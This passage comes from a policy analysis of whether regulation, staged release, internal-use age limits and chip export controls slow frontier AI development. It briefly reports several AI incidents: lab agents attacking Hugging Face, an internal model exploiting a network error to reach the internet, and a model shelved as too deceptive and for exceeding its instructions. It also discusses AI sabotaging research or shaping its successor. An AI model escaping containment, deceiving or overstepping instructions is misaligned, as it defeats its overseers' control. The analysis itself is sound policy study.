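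Critics dispute how much the cost figures prove. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that overnight costs exclude interest, which accounts for much of the cost of a delay. They also argue that the study's data are selective and that it ignores known problems with the French figures. Independently checked costs for China, Japan and South Korea are mostly unavailable. Differences in building times are easier to verify and also support, though less precisely, the conclusion that countries that built standard designs continuously did better than the United States.

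These studies suggest that regulation made construction longer and less predictable, and that this did far more damage because borrowing was expensive and utilities no longer needed the power. None of them isolates the effect of regulation. A fair test would compare similar plants begun in the same year under different rules.

When reactor construction slowed, American utilities burned more coal. Construction did not simply move abroad, since a power station in France cannot supply Ohio. Lang estimates that the world lost substantial benefits when nuclear growth stalled, mainly because nuclear power would have replaced coal and gas, which kill people through air pollution. That estimate assumes the rapid progress of the 1960s could have continued. Those losses have to be weighed against the accidents that stricter rules prevented, which nobody can count. American reactors have had no accident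 as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, but reactors built to the older rules might also have run safely.

### Would approval slow AI in the same way?

Prior approval slowed medicines and reactors because the regulator could refuse an application, and because developers could not proceed until it decided. No American agency yet has that power over frontier AI models. If one gained it, its officials might become more cautious than the law requires. Alexander Schmidt, FDA commissioner in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the agency had approved but never one on a drug it had failed to approve. An AI regulator would face similar pressure after a disaster, though politicians worried about China might press it to be less cautious.

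Medicines and reactors are also hard to use in secret. A drug company earns almost nothing from a drug until it can sell it, and a utility earns nothing from a reactor until it can switch it on. A frontier AI company can profit from an unreleased model by using it for research, so only a permit required before training or internal use would hold the company back as drug and reactor rules do. The data centres that train the models are physical sites, like power stations, so a regulator could inspect them.

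The FDA had influence over drug companies everywhere because any company that wanted to sell to American patients had to meet American standards, wherever it did its research. A licensing law could similarly cover foreign AI companies that sell to American customers. It would do little about models with downloadable weights, which anyone can copy from a foreign website and run at home, and it would not stop a foreign government from using its own companies' models.

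Waiting is a serious problem for AI companies too, but for a different reason. A half-built reactor earns nothing while the interest adds up. An AI company waiting for permission can still rent out its chips or serve customers with an older model, but it falls behind its competitors. A patent protects a drug from copies for years, so a drug company can wait 14 months for the FDA and still make a profit. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, an AI model that waited 14 months would come out about 16 points behind rivals that did not have to wait. A company facing that delay might skip a generation, launch abroad first or keep the model for its own use.

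## Does staged release slow development or only access?

A company that holds back a finished model can usually still use it to build the next one, so staged release tends to delay public access much more than research. OpenAI's research slowed in the summer of 2026 because the company paused training, not because of staged release.

### Three stages and four effects on the next model

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. External deployment can happen in two steps, first to chosen outsiders and then to the public. A rule or a company's own policy can therefore hold back public release, limited outside access or use inside the company, and each restriction affects the next model differently.

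Releasing a model brings in revenue, which pays for chips and staff, but serving it to users takes up chips that could be used for research. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for GPT-6 Astra in September strained OpenAI's compute so much that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A short delay can therefore help research. For example, if a popular release cut the share of a company's compute used for research from 40% to 30%, research would slow by 13%, assuming, as Gan does, that its pace grows with the square root of compute. Holding the model back for 60 days would then save about eight days of research. Over a longer period, the company would have fewer chips because of the lost revenue.

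Users also find faults that the developer missed. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that early testers complained about Astra getting stuck in loops and stopping before it finished tasks. OpenAI thought some testers had missed last-minute improvements but accepted that it had more to fix. A company that shares a model with only a few partners gets less of this feedback, and fewer conversations to train on.

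Rivals, including Chinese ones, cannot distil a model (train their own models on its outputs) if they cannot query it, so withholding a model slows the companies behind the leader more than it slows the leader.

The last effect is on AI-assisted research, and only a limit on internal use reduces it.

| What the company holds back | Revenue from the model | User data | Rivals' chance to distil it | AI-assisted research |
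|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release only | Lower | Less | Smaller | Unchanged |
| All outside access | None | None | None, short of theft | Unchanged |
| Outside access and internal use | None | None | None, short of theft | Older models only |

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. At first it published only a version with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

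OpenAI and outside partners used the time to study misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. In a survey, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version OpenAI had released in August. By then, two Brown University researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own model of the same size, also in August, after training it with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

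OpenAI kept developing models during GPT-2's staged release. In September 2019 its researchers published a method for training GPT-2 on human preferences, an early version of the technique behind ChatGPT. GPT-3 followed in May 2020, more than 15 months after GPT-2. The previous gap, from GPT-1 to GPT-2, was 8 months, but GPT-3 was also a much bigger step. The number of parameters grew about 13-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and 117-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or about 37% a month before the staged release began and 36% a month afterwards. Parameter count is a crude measure of progress, and three models are a small sample, but these figures give no sign that staging the release slowed OpenAI's development.

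### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, including Apple. The model is very good at finding security flaws in software, and MacRumors (2026) explains that Anthropic limits access because the model could also exploit those flaws. The selected organisations get a head start on repairing their software.

Anthropic released a public model, Claude Fable 5, in June, about two months later. It has kept the Mythos models restricted, so most customers have no date for access to Mythos itself.

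These limits did not apply to Anthropic's own staff, who were using an early version of Mythos by late February, before any outside partner had it. The company did not say it was slowing down, and in August it still insisted that its safety measures were good enough to make that unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its public models also improved quickly. Claude Fable 5.2's gain of 12 ECI points in five months was about twice the recent rate for the best models. Revenue from a full release of Mythos might have helped Anthropic move even faster, but the scores show no sign of a slowdown.

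### When OpenAI paused training

OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, because it restricted its own research as well as the release:

- In July, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more secure way to run code fairly quickly. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.
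- On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. It expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.
- On 28 August it restarted a large reinforcement learning run that it had held back for longer.
- On 3 September it launched Astra for a limited set of organisations and promised access for paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

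Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI announced the slower release. The effect on research varied by project. If the hold on the large run began in the second half of July, it lasted four to six weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledged that some smaller experiments were still waiting in September. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already described "great cost and delays to frontier research."

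The new safeguards also use computing power for as long as they run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, that cuts the monitored work by a sixth. If all of a company's research computing were monitored inference, the formula Tadepalli uses would give a slowdown of 8%, or 17% if the monitoring also took chips from AI agents doing the research. The real figure must be lower, because much research computing is not inference.

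This is the clearest case of a frontier company slowing its own development, but the evidence comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to look responsible. Outsiders also could not have detected the pause from test scores, because at a rate of 14 ECI points a year, losing two weeks of all progress would lower a score by about half a point.

Lorica's *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training again in September after an internal model exploited a network error to get limited internet access. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Such a requirement would make development itself conditional on safety.

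### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). OpenAI had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially on work without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

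The next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. The cancelled model would have appeared in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new top model, depending on the October date. OpenAI released smaller GPT-6.1 models in the meantime.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI achieved this within eleven weeks of launching GPT-6 Astra, so development continued. The company may still have lost some time, because engineers correcting the model's behaviour could not work on something else.

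Whether OpenAI's own staff could use GPT-6.1 Astra matters more for the pace of research than whether the public could. According to OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the company had introduced an alignment test (a check that a model behaves as its developer intends) that a model must pass before staff can use it. If GPT-6.1 Astra failed that test, researchers had to use an older assistant for some weeks. If it passed and failed only the standard for release, they could keep using it even though the public never got it.

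### Government testing before release

US government testing before release is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISI, access to major models before and after release. A company that stopped all work for the full 30-day review in the June executive order would lose about 1.2 ECI points of progress at the recent rate. But it can train its next model or use the one under test during the review.

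Government requests can cover release as well as testing. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with the government approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). For customers waiting for access, this is close to a licensing system, although no law requires it. A company may hesitate to refuse a government that buys its products and controls its exports. Mowshowitz objects to the same kind of informal power when he complains that officials stopped Claude Fable 5 without a proper procedure.

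Even this strict form of staged release applied to customers, not to OpenAI's researchers. Amodei wants Congress to require testing and auditing, but that would delay research only if the tests came before internal use, as in the SAFE AI Act.

### What happened when Italy lost ChatGPT

Countries have sometimes gone without AI products available elsewhere. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April.

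*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) measured how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected the hourly output of professional programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The study covered more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. It subtracted the change in the other countries from the change in Italy to remove the effect of anything that affected programmers everywhere, such as a holiday. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered.

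The recovery probably came from people getting around the block. Italian searches for tools that bypass internet blocks rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a significant increase relative to a weighted mix of other countries that had matched Italy's earlier trend. This is good evidence of evasion, but it does not show that the same programmers used the tools.

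The fall in output is less certain. In a later study of more than 36,000 GitHub users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the same two economists found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so losing a coding agent in 2026 would probably disrupt work more than the ban did.

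Companies have also launched AI products later in the European Union than in the United States.

| Product | US launch | EU launch | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
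| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

Regulation was one reason for these delays. Ireland's data regulator had asked Google for more information before Bard's launch, and Apple attributed its delay to the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Companies also stagger launches to add languages and servers. The developers kept working in the meantime. Google moved Bard to a stronger model, PaLM 2, in May 2023, two months before Europeans could use it. A delay in one market could slow development if the company lost enough revenue, but these companies were selling nearly everywhere else.

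### An age limit for AI research assistants

The AI Futures Project's proposal to let only older models work on AI research would restrict development directly. Under a nine-month rule, a company could finish a model in January and sell it in February, but could not use it to help build the next one until October. At the recent rate of progress, the best model allowed to do AI research would be about 10.5 points behind the newest model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

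How much this slows research depends on how quickly the assistants are improving. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to their usefulness, which doubles every d months. When a rule with a minimum age of L months begins, the pace falls to this fraction of its unrestricted level:

pace = 2^(−L/d)

| Months for usefulness to double | Pace under a three-month rule | Pace under a nine-month rule |
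|---|---|---|
| 36 | 94% | 84% |
| 18 | 89% | 71% |
| 9 | 79% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% |

The formula is a simplification that applies only at the start. As progress slows, a nine-month-old model is closer to the newest one, so the pace partly recovers. But the formula shows why the AI Futures Project expects the rule to allow faster progress than its compute minimums at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. The delay would come mostly when AI was speeding up its own development, which is when the group most wants extra time.

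The rule is also meant to delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals. Auditors and outside users would have nine months to notice such behaviour before the model worked on anything important to the next generation of models.

Auditors would check compliance by looking at what each recent model had been doing and deciding whether it counted as AI research. Dean and Larsen's proposed logs would help by recording which model ran each job. Ordinary programming tasks that also help with research, such as speeding up a data pipeline, would be hard to classify. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. It suggests that companies could instead do all their safety research on the compute set aside for published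 work.

A company might also retrain an old model and claim that its age had not changed, or use data from a new model to improve an old one. The rule would therefore need to count a model's age from its last substantial retraining. It would also have to cover other companies' models, or researchers could rent a rival's newest model.

### The gap between companies and the public

One objection to staged release is that it widens the gap between the models companies have and those the public sees. If a company delays its releases by three months while its research advances at 14 ECI points a year, its best internal model will be a further 3.5 points ahead of its best public one. Legislators and cyber defenders then have less experience with upcoming capabilities, while the company benefits from the stronger model. GPT-2 and Mythos both fit this pattern.

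An age limit on internal use could reverse the gap between internal and public models, because companies would have a reason to sell a new model while their own researchers were still waiting to use it. The AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap" and considers it likely under its rule. But the nine-month wait would start when training ends, so a company could keep a model secret for that time and then use it internally.

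Other proposals would close this loophole by requiring three to nine months of public use before a model may help with research. Lorica, who is sceptical of new AI regulation in general, doubts that public use would reveal the risks of giving a model access to a company's research tools and training systems. This is a strong objection because customers mostly give models different tasks and fewer permissions, although months of public use would still expose general habits such as deception. A bigger drawback is that a company would have to release every model it wanted to use for research. OpenAI could not have used GPT-6.1 Astra for research without first releasing it, even though the company considered it too deceptive to sell.

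Companies can also narrow the gap in what people know about a model without giving everyone access to it. OpenAI warned of Astra's possible hacking abilities almost four weeks before the launch. MacRumors reported that by then Astra had also solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, using about $2,000 of computing. Outside evaluators with the access Anthropic has offered could describe unreleased models more reliably than the company's own announcements do. But for defenders, reading about a model is a poor substitute for testing their systems against it, and limited access, such as Apple's to Mythos, allows only the organisations a company chooses to do that testing.

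## Have chip export controls slowed China's AI?

Export controls are the only strong limit on compute that already applies to frontier AI developers, though only to those in China. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones, and their best models have trailed the best American models by four to 14 months since 2023. It is harder to establish how much of that lag comes from the controls. Nvidia redesigned chips to fit the rules, smugglers sold restricted chips, and Chinese companies rented computing abroad and trained their models on the output of American models.

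### Chips, memory and machines

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips in California, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) chips sit beside each processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes.

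The United States restricts exports to China of AI chips, the memory they use and the machines that make them. Its rules also cover products that foreign companies make with American technology, and the Netherlands and Japan have added their own restrictions. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, uses older machines and prints fine patterns in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

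A ban on chips reduces a country's compute within months, once buyers have used up their stocks, while a ban on chipmaking machines takes years to have its full effect because it limits the chips the country can make for itself. A ban on chips alone would protect Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition at home and still let them buy the machines they need to supply that market.

### Rules that kept changing

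The US Commerce Department rates chips by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip in 2023, does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800.

The first rule required a licence for chips that scored 4,800 or more on processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia kept the processing speed, cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained V3, the basis of the R1 model that startled investors in January 2025, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could sell legally until late 2023. V3 is weak evidence that the controls failed, because the first rule barely restricted the chips DeepSeek used.

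In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test and added lower limits, including one at 2,400 on its measure of total processing performance. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368. It does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100 but reads from memory faster, so it is poor for training and good for inference. Inference is used both to serve customers and in reinforcement learning, where a model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task.

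| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips and advanced chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | Tighter chip limits, which also cover companies with Chinese parents anywhere in the world |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for most of the world |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, which stops sales |
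| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The administration agrees to allow H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing for the H200 |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, and licences for five more countries |

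The H200 does more than six times as much arithmetic as the H20, so allowing it was a much larger concession. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits. Accounts differ on how strictly the department judges H200 applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that the official in charge of export controls pressed staff to speed up approvals.

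McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would ban exports of ASML's immersion lithography machines. Those are the most advanced chipmaking machines China can still buy.

### How much computing does China have?

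Huawei makes China's best-known AI chips. The table compares its Ascend 910C, which it began to ship widely in 2025, with three Nvidia chips. Nvidia published the figures for its own chips, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated those for the 910C.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Sale to China in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4.0 | With a licence |
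| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 | 3.2 | Made in China |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 4.8 | With a licence |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 8.0 | Barred |

One Huawei 910C does about a third of the work of an Nvidia B200. Huawei makes up for this by joining 384 of them into a single system, which outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system by about 70% but draws nearly four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so the number of chips matters more than the power they use. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year, whereas Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year.

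In an earlier study, *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), McGuire estimated total computing power by multiplying the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip. Huawei's total for 2025 was about 5% of Nvidia's, and McGuire forecast that it would fall to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's total would grow faster than Huawei's. McGuire supports the controls. The forecast depends on how many working chips SMIC can produce and how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Huawei can get, neither of which outsiders can observe well.

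Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the installed computing power in the large AI systems they could identify, and China 15%. The survey dates from March 2025 and covers perhaps a fifth of the world's capacity at most. Chinese companies have also had reasons to hide what they own.

Chinese developers also tend to use less compute than OpenAI to train their leading models. In data from Epoch AI, most leading Chinese models of 2025 took between 3 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a fifth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 two years earlier. A rougher estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 16 times as much as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model released three months later.

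These shortages have causes besides export controls. American companies spend far more on data centres than Chinese ones do. After the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, partly to help domestic chipmakers. That October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero.

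### How many months behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones in 2026 range from about one month to a year. Most of the spread comes from the choice of tests and from two different meanings of "behind", which *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) separates. The backward-looking gap is the time since American models first had the ability that the best Chinese model has now. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model, so it has to be forecast.

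The US government's testing centre, CAISI, measured the backward-looking gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task from this equation:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

Each additional 200 points on the resulting scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so DeepSeek V4 would solve about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that the model performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old at the time.

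On the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag was only two months. DeepSeek V4 scored 90% on a public set of science questions, against GPT-5.5's 96%. The gap was much wider on tests the developers could not have seen in full. V4 scored 44% against 78% on a private programming test, and 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles. CAISI's figure is more convincing because a developer can train towards a public test, deliberately or not.

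Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, narrowed the gap between Chinese and US models in July. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the model-ranking company Arena, thought it put Chinese models two to three months behind, down from six to nine. The same week, an unnamed Anthropic executive put that company's lead over Chinese competitors at six to twelve months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 凤凰网.

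scaling01 got different answers from two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives much of its weight to agents and short coding tasks, Kimi K3 was less than two months behind. On the ECI it was about five. The official score that Epoch AI later gave it, 157, was slightly higher than scaling01's preliminary one and implies about four.

| Estimate | Date | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
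| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | To December 2025 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek's chosen tests | April 2026 | 2 |
| NIST, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on the ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, time to match Claude Mythos Preview | From April 2026 | About 9 to 11 |

On the ECI, the gap was about seven months in November 2025 and about four in July 2026. The first figure comes from Kimi K2 Thinking, which reached a level in November that OpenAI had passed in April. The gap has probably grown since July. American models passed a score of 157 in March 2026, so unless a newer Chinese model has beaten that score, the gap had doubled to eight months by November 2026. That month, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to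 nine months. With so few releases, one strong model can move the figure by several months, and the gap has shown no steady trend.

A Chinese model can also be weaker in some areas than a single number suggests. CAISI and its British counterpart tested how well Kimi K3 could attack software (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). All these comparisons use released models, so the gap between the best internal models could be wider.

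The lag is still smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and developers also use 2.5 times as much compute each year. Effective compute then grows 7.5-fold a year, so a developer with one-sixteenth of the compute would be about 16 months behind. Kimi K2 Thinking was seven months behind. The difference of roughly nine months must come from better methods, help from American models or compute that the estimates missed.

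### What companies report

Chinese developers have complained about a lack of chips for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to less training compute. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that American companies devote large amounts of compute to next-generation research, while Chinese companies use most of theirs to serve customers.

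In Lin's account, the chip shortage has roughly the effect that a cap on research compute is meant to have, but it limits research because developers serve customers first, not because of a rule about how to divide the chips. Developers have reasons to exaggerate a shortage, since it can excuse a weak model and support a request for state help. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in 2025 that the company had enough chips for training, though it later spent less than planned, partly because it could not get chips.

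Research on sellers is more systematic. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), economists at the New York Fed and elsewhere studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. These suppliers were more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not target, and did not find replacements at home or in friendly countries. They lost about $130 billion in total market value, and their profits, bank loans and employment fell.

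Nvidia is an exception because customers outside China would buy nearly everything it made. Its research spending rose from $7.3 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, though it wrote off $4.5 billion of H20 stock and orders after the April 2025 restriction. If the controls held back American chip research, they did so at companies with weaker demand.

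Chinese chip companies gained customers. Cambricon, a Beijing designer of AI chips, had revenue of 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, more than 40 times as much as a year earlier. Huawei's research spending grew from 143 billion yuan in 2021 to 180 billion in 2024. Neither figure shows how much of the growth came from American controls rather than from the worldwide boom in AI or Chinese subsidies.

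### Smuggled and rented chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers evading export controls had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20s there legally that year. A million H20s can do about as much arithmetic per second as 150,000 H100s, so smuggled chips may have added nearly as much training compute as Nvidia's legal sales.

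Prosecutions reveal only a small part of chip smuggling. In one of the larger cases, the US Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a network that moved or tried to move $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Each chip costs about $30,000, so the network handled or tried to handle about 5,000 of them.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how a company can obtain chips through paperwork rather than smuggling. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States extended its controls to Chinese-owned companies everywhere, a newly formed Singaporean entity took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia partner. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. McGuire, citing the New York Times, writes that it then signed Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and bought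 billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence because the company was Singaporean on paper.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on its "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers. One possible source was the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions. US rules do not stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

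Senators questioned Huang about this on 3 December 2026. He acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, described new software for detecting smuggling, and added that "no company alone can stop smuggling."

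The most important question for measuring the controls' effect was how many chips had reached Chinese companies. Huang gave no figure, and McGuire thinks investigators will have to go through the records of Nvidia and all its customers to find out.

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia chips could legally rent time on them in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Engineers in Beijing could, for example, train a model on chips in Malaysia. Renting helps Chinese AI development nearly as much as owning the chips would, but the United States keeps more control over rented chips because it can still cut off a data centre abroad.

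The rule that took effect on 19 November tries to do that. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts:

- Sellers need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to Chinese companies, wherever it is. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million.
- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
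- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, except those for American-owned companies.
- Chip factories face stricter checks on whom they manufacture for, because Chinese designers had used intermediaries to get AI chips made abroad.

The limit of 12 million equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of full speed, these would take more than five months to train a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking, so a company that stays under the limit at one site can do little at the frontier. The rule counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one, but counts unconnected ones separately, so a developer could still spread smaller experiments across several sites and find better methods that way.

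### Learning from American models

Chips can also matter less if a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. This method, called distillation, saves it much of the trial and error that the first developer went through.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026). In talks with American officials that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. Many developers use it, and it is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models with it. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quoted a US official who considered distillation the main reason for China's recent gains.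 Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

scaling01 looked for signs of it in the pace of progress. Some time between August and October 2025, Chinese developers began to improve faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute. Distillation would explain that. But so would the ordinary advantage of following someone who has already shown what works, or training aimed at the kinds of tasks the index contains. scaling01 also selected the two fastest-rising Chinese companies, which exaggerates the effect.

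American and Chinese developers borrow from each other. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. This lowers their costs but does not give them abilities beyond the American frontier, so it affects the gap less than Chinese borrowing does.

### A lag or a stimulus?

Supporters conclude that the controls have put China measurably behind. Critics answer that the controls have pushed China to build its own chips and use compute more efficiently, and will leave the United States with less influence. Huang told the Senate that America is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. Governments faced the same dilemma over exports of computers during the Cold War and over exports of satellites.

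Both effects could be real, with the lag coming first and the stronger Chinese industry later. But the two accounts make different predictions:

| Measurement | If the controls mainly cause a lag | If they mainly stimulate China |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power of Chinese chips, relative to Nvidia's | Stays level or falls | Rises |
| Capability per FLOP of training | Similar to American models of the same date | Higher than in American models |
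| After large H200 deliveries | The model gap narrows | The gap changes little, and Huawei loses sales |
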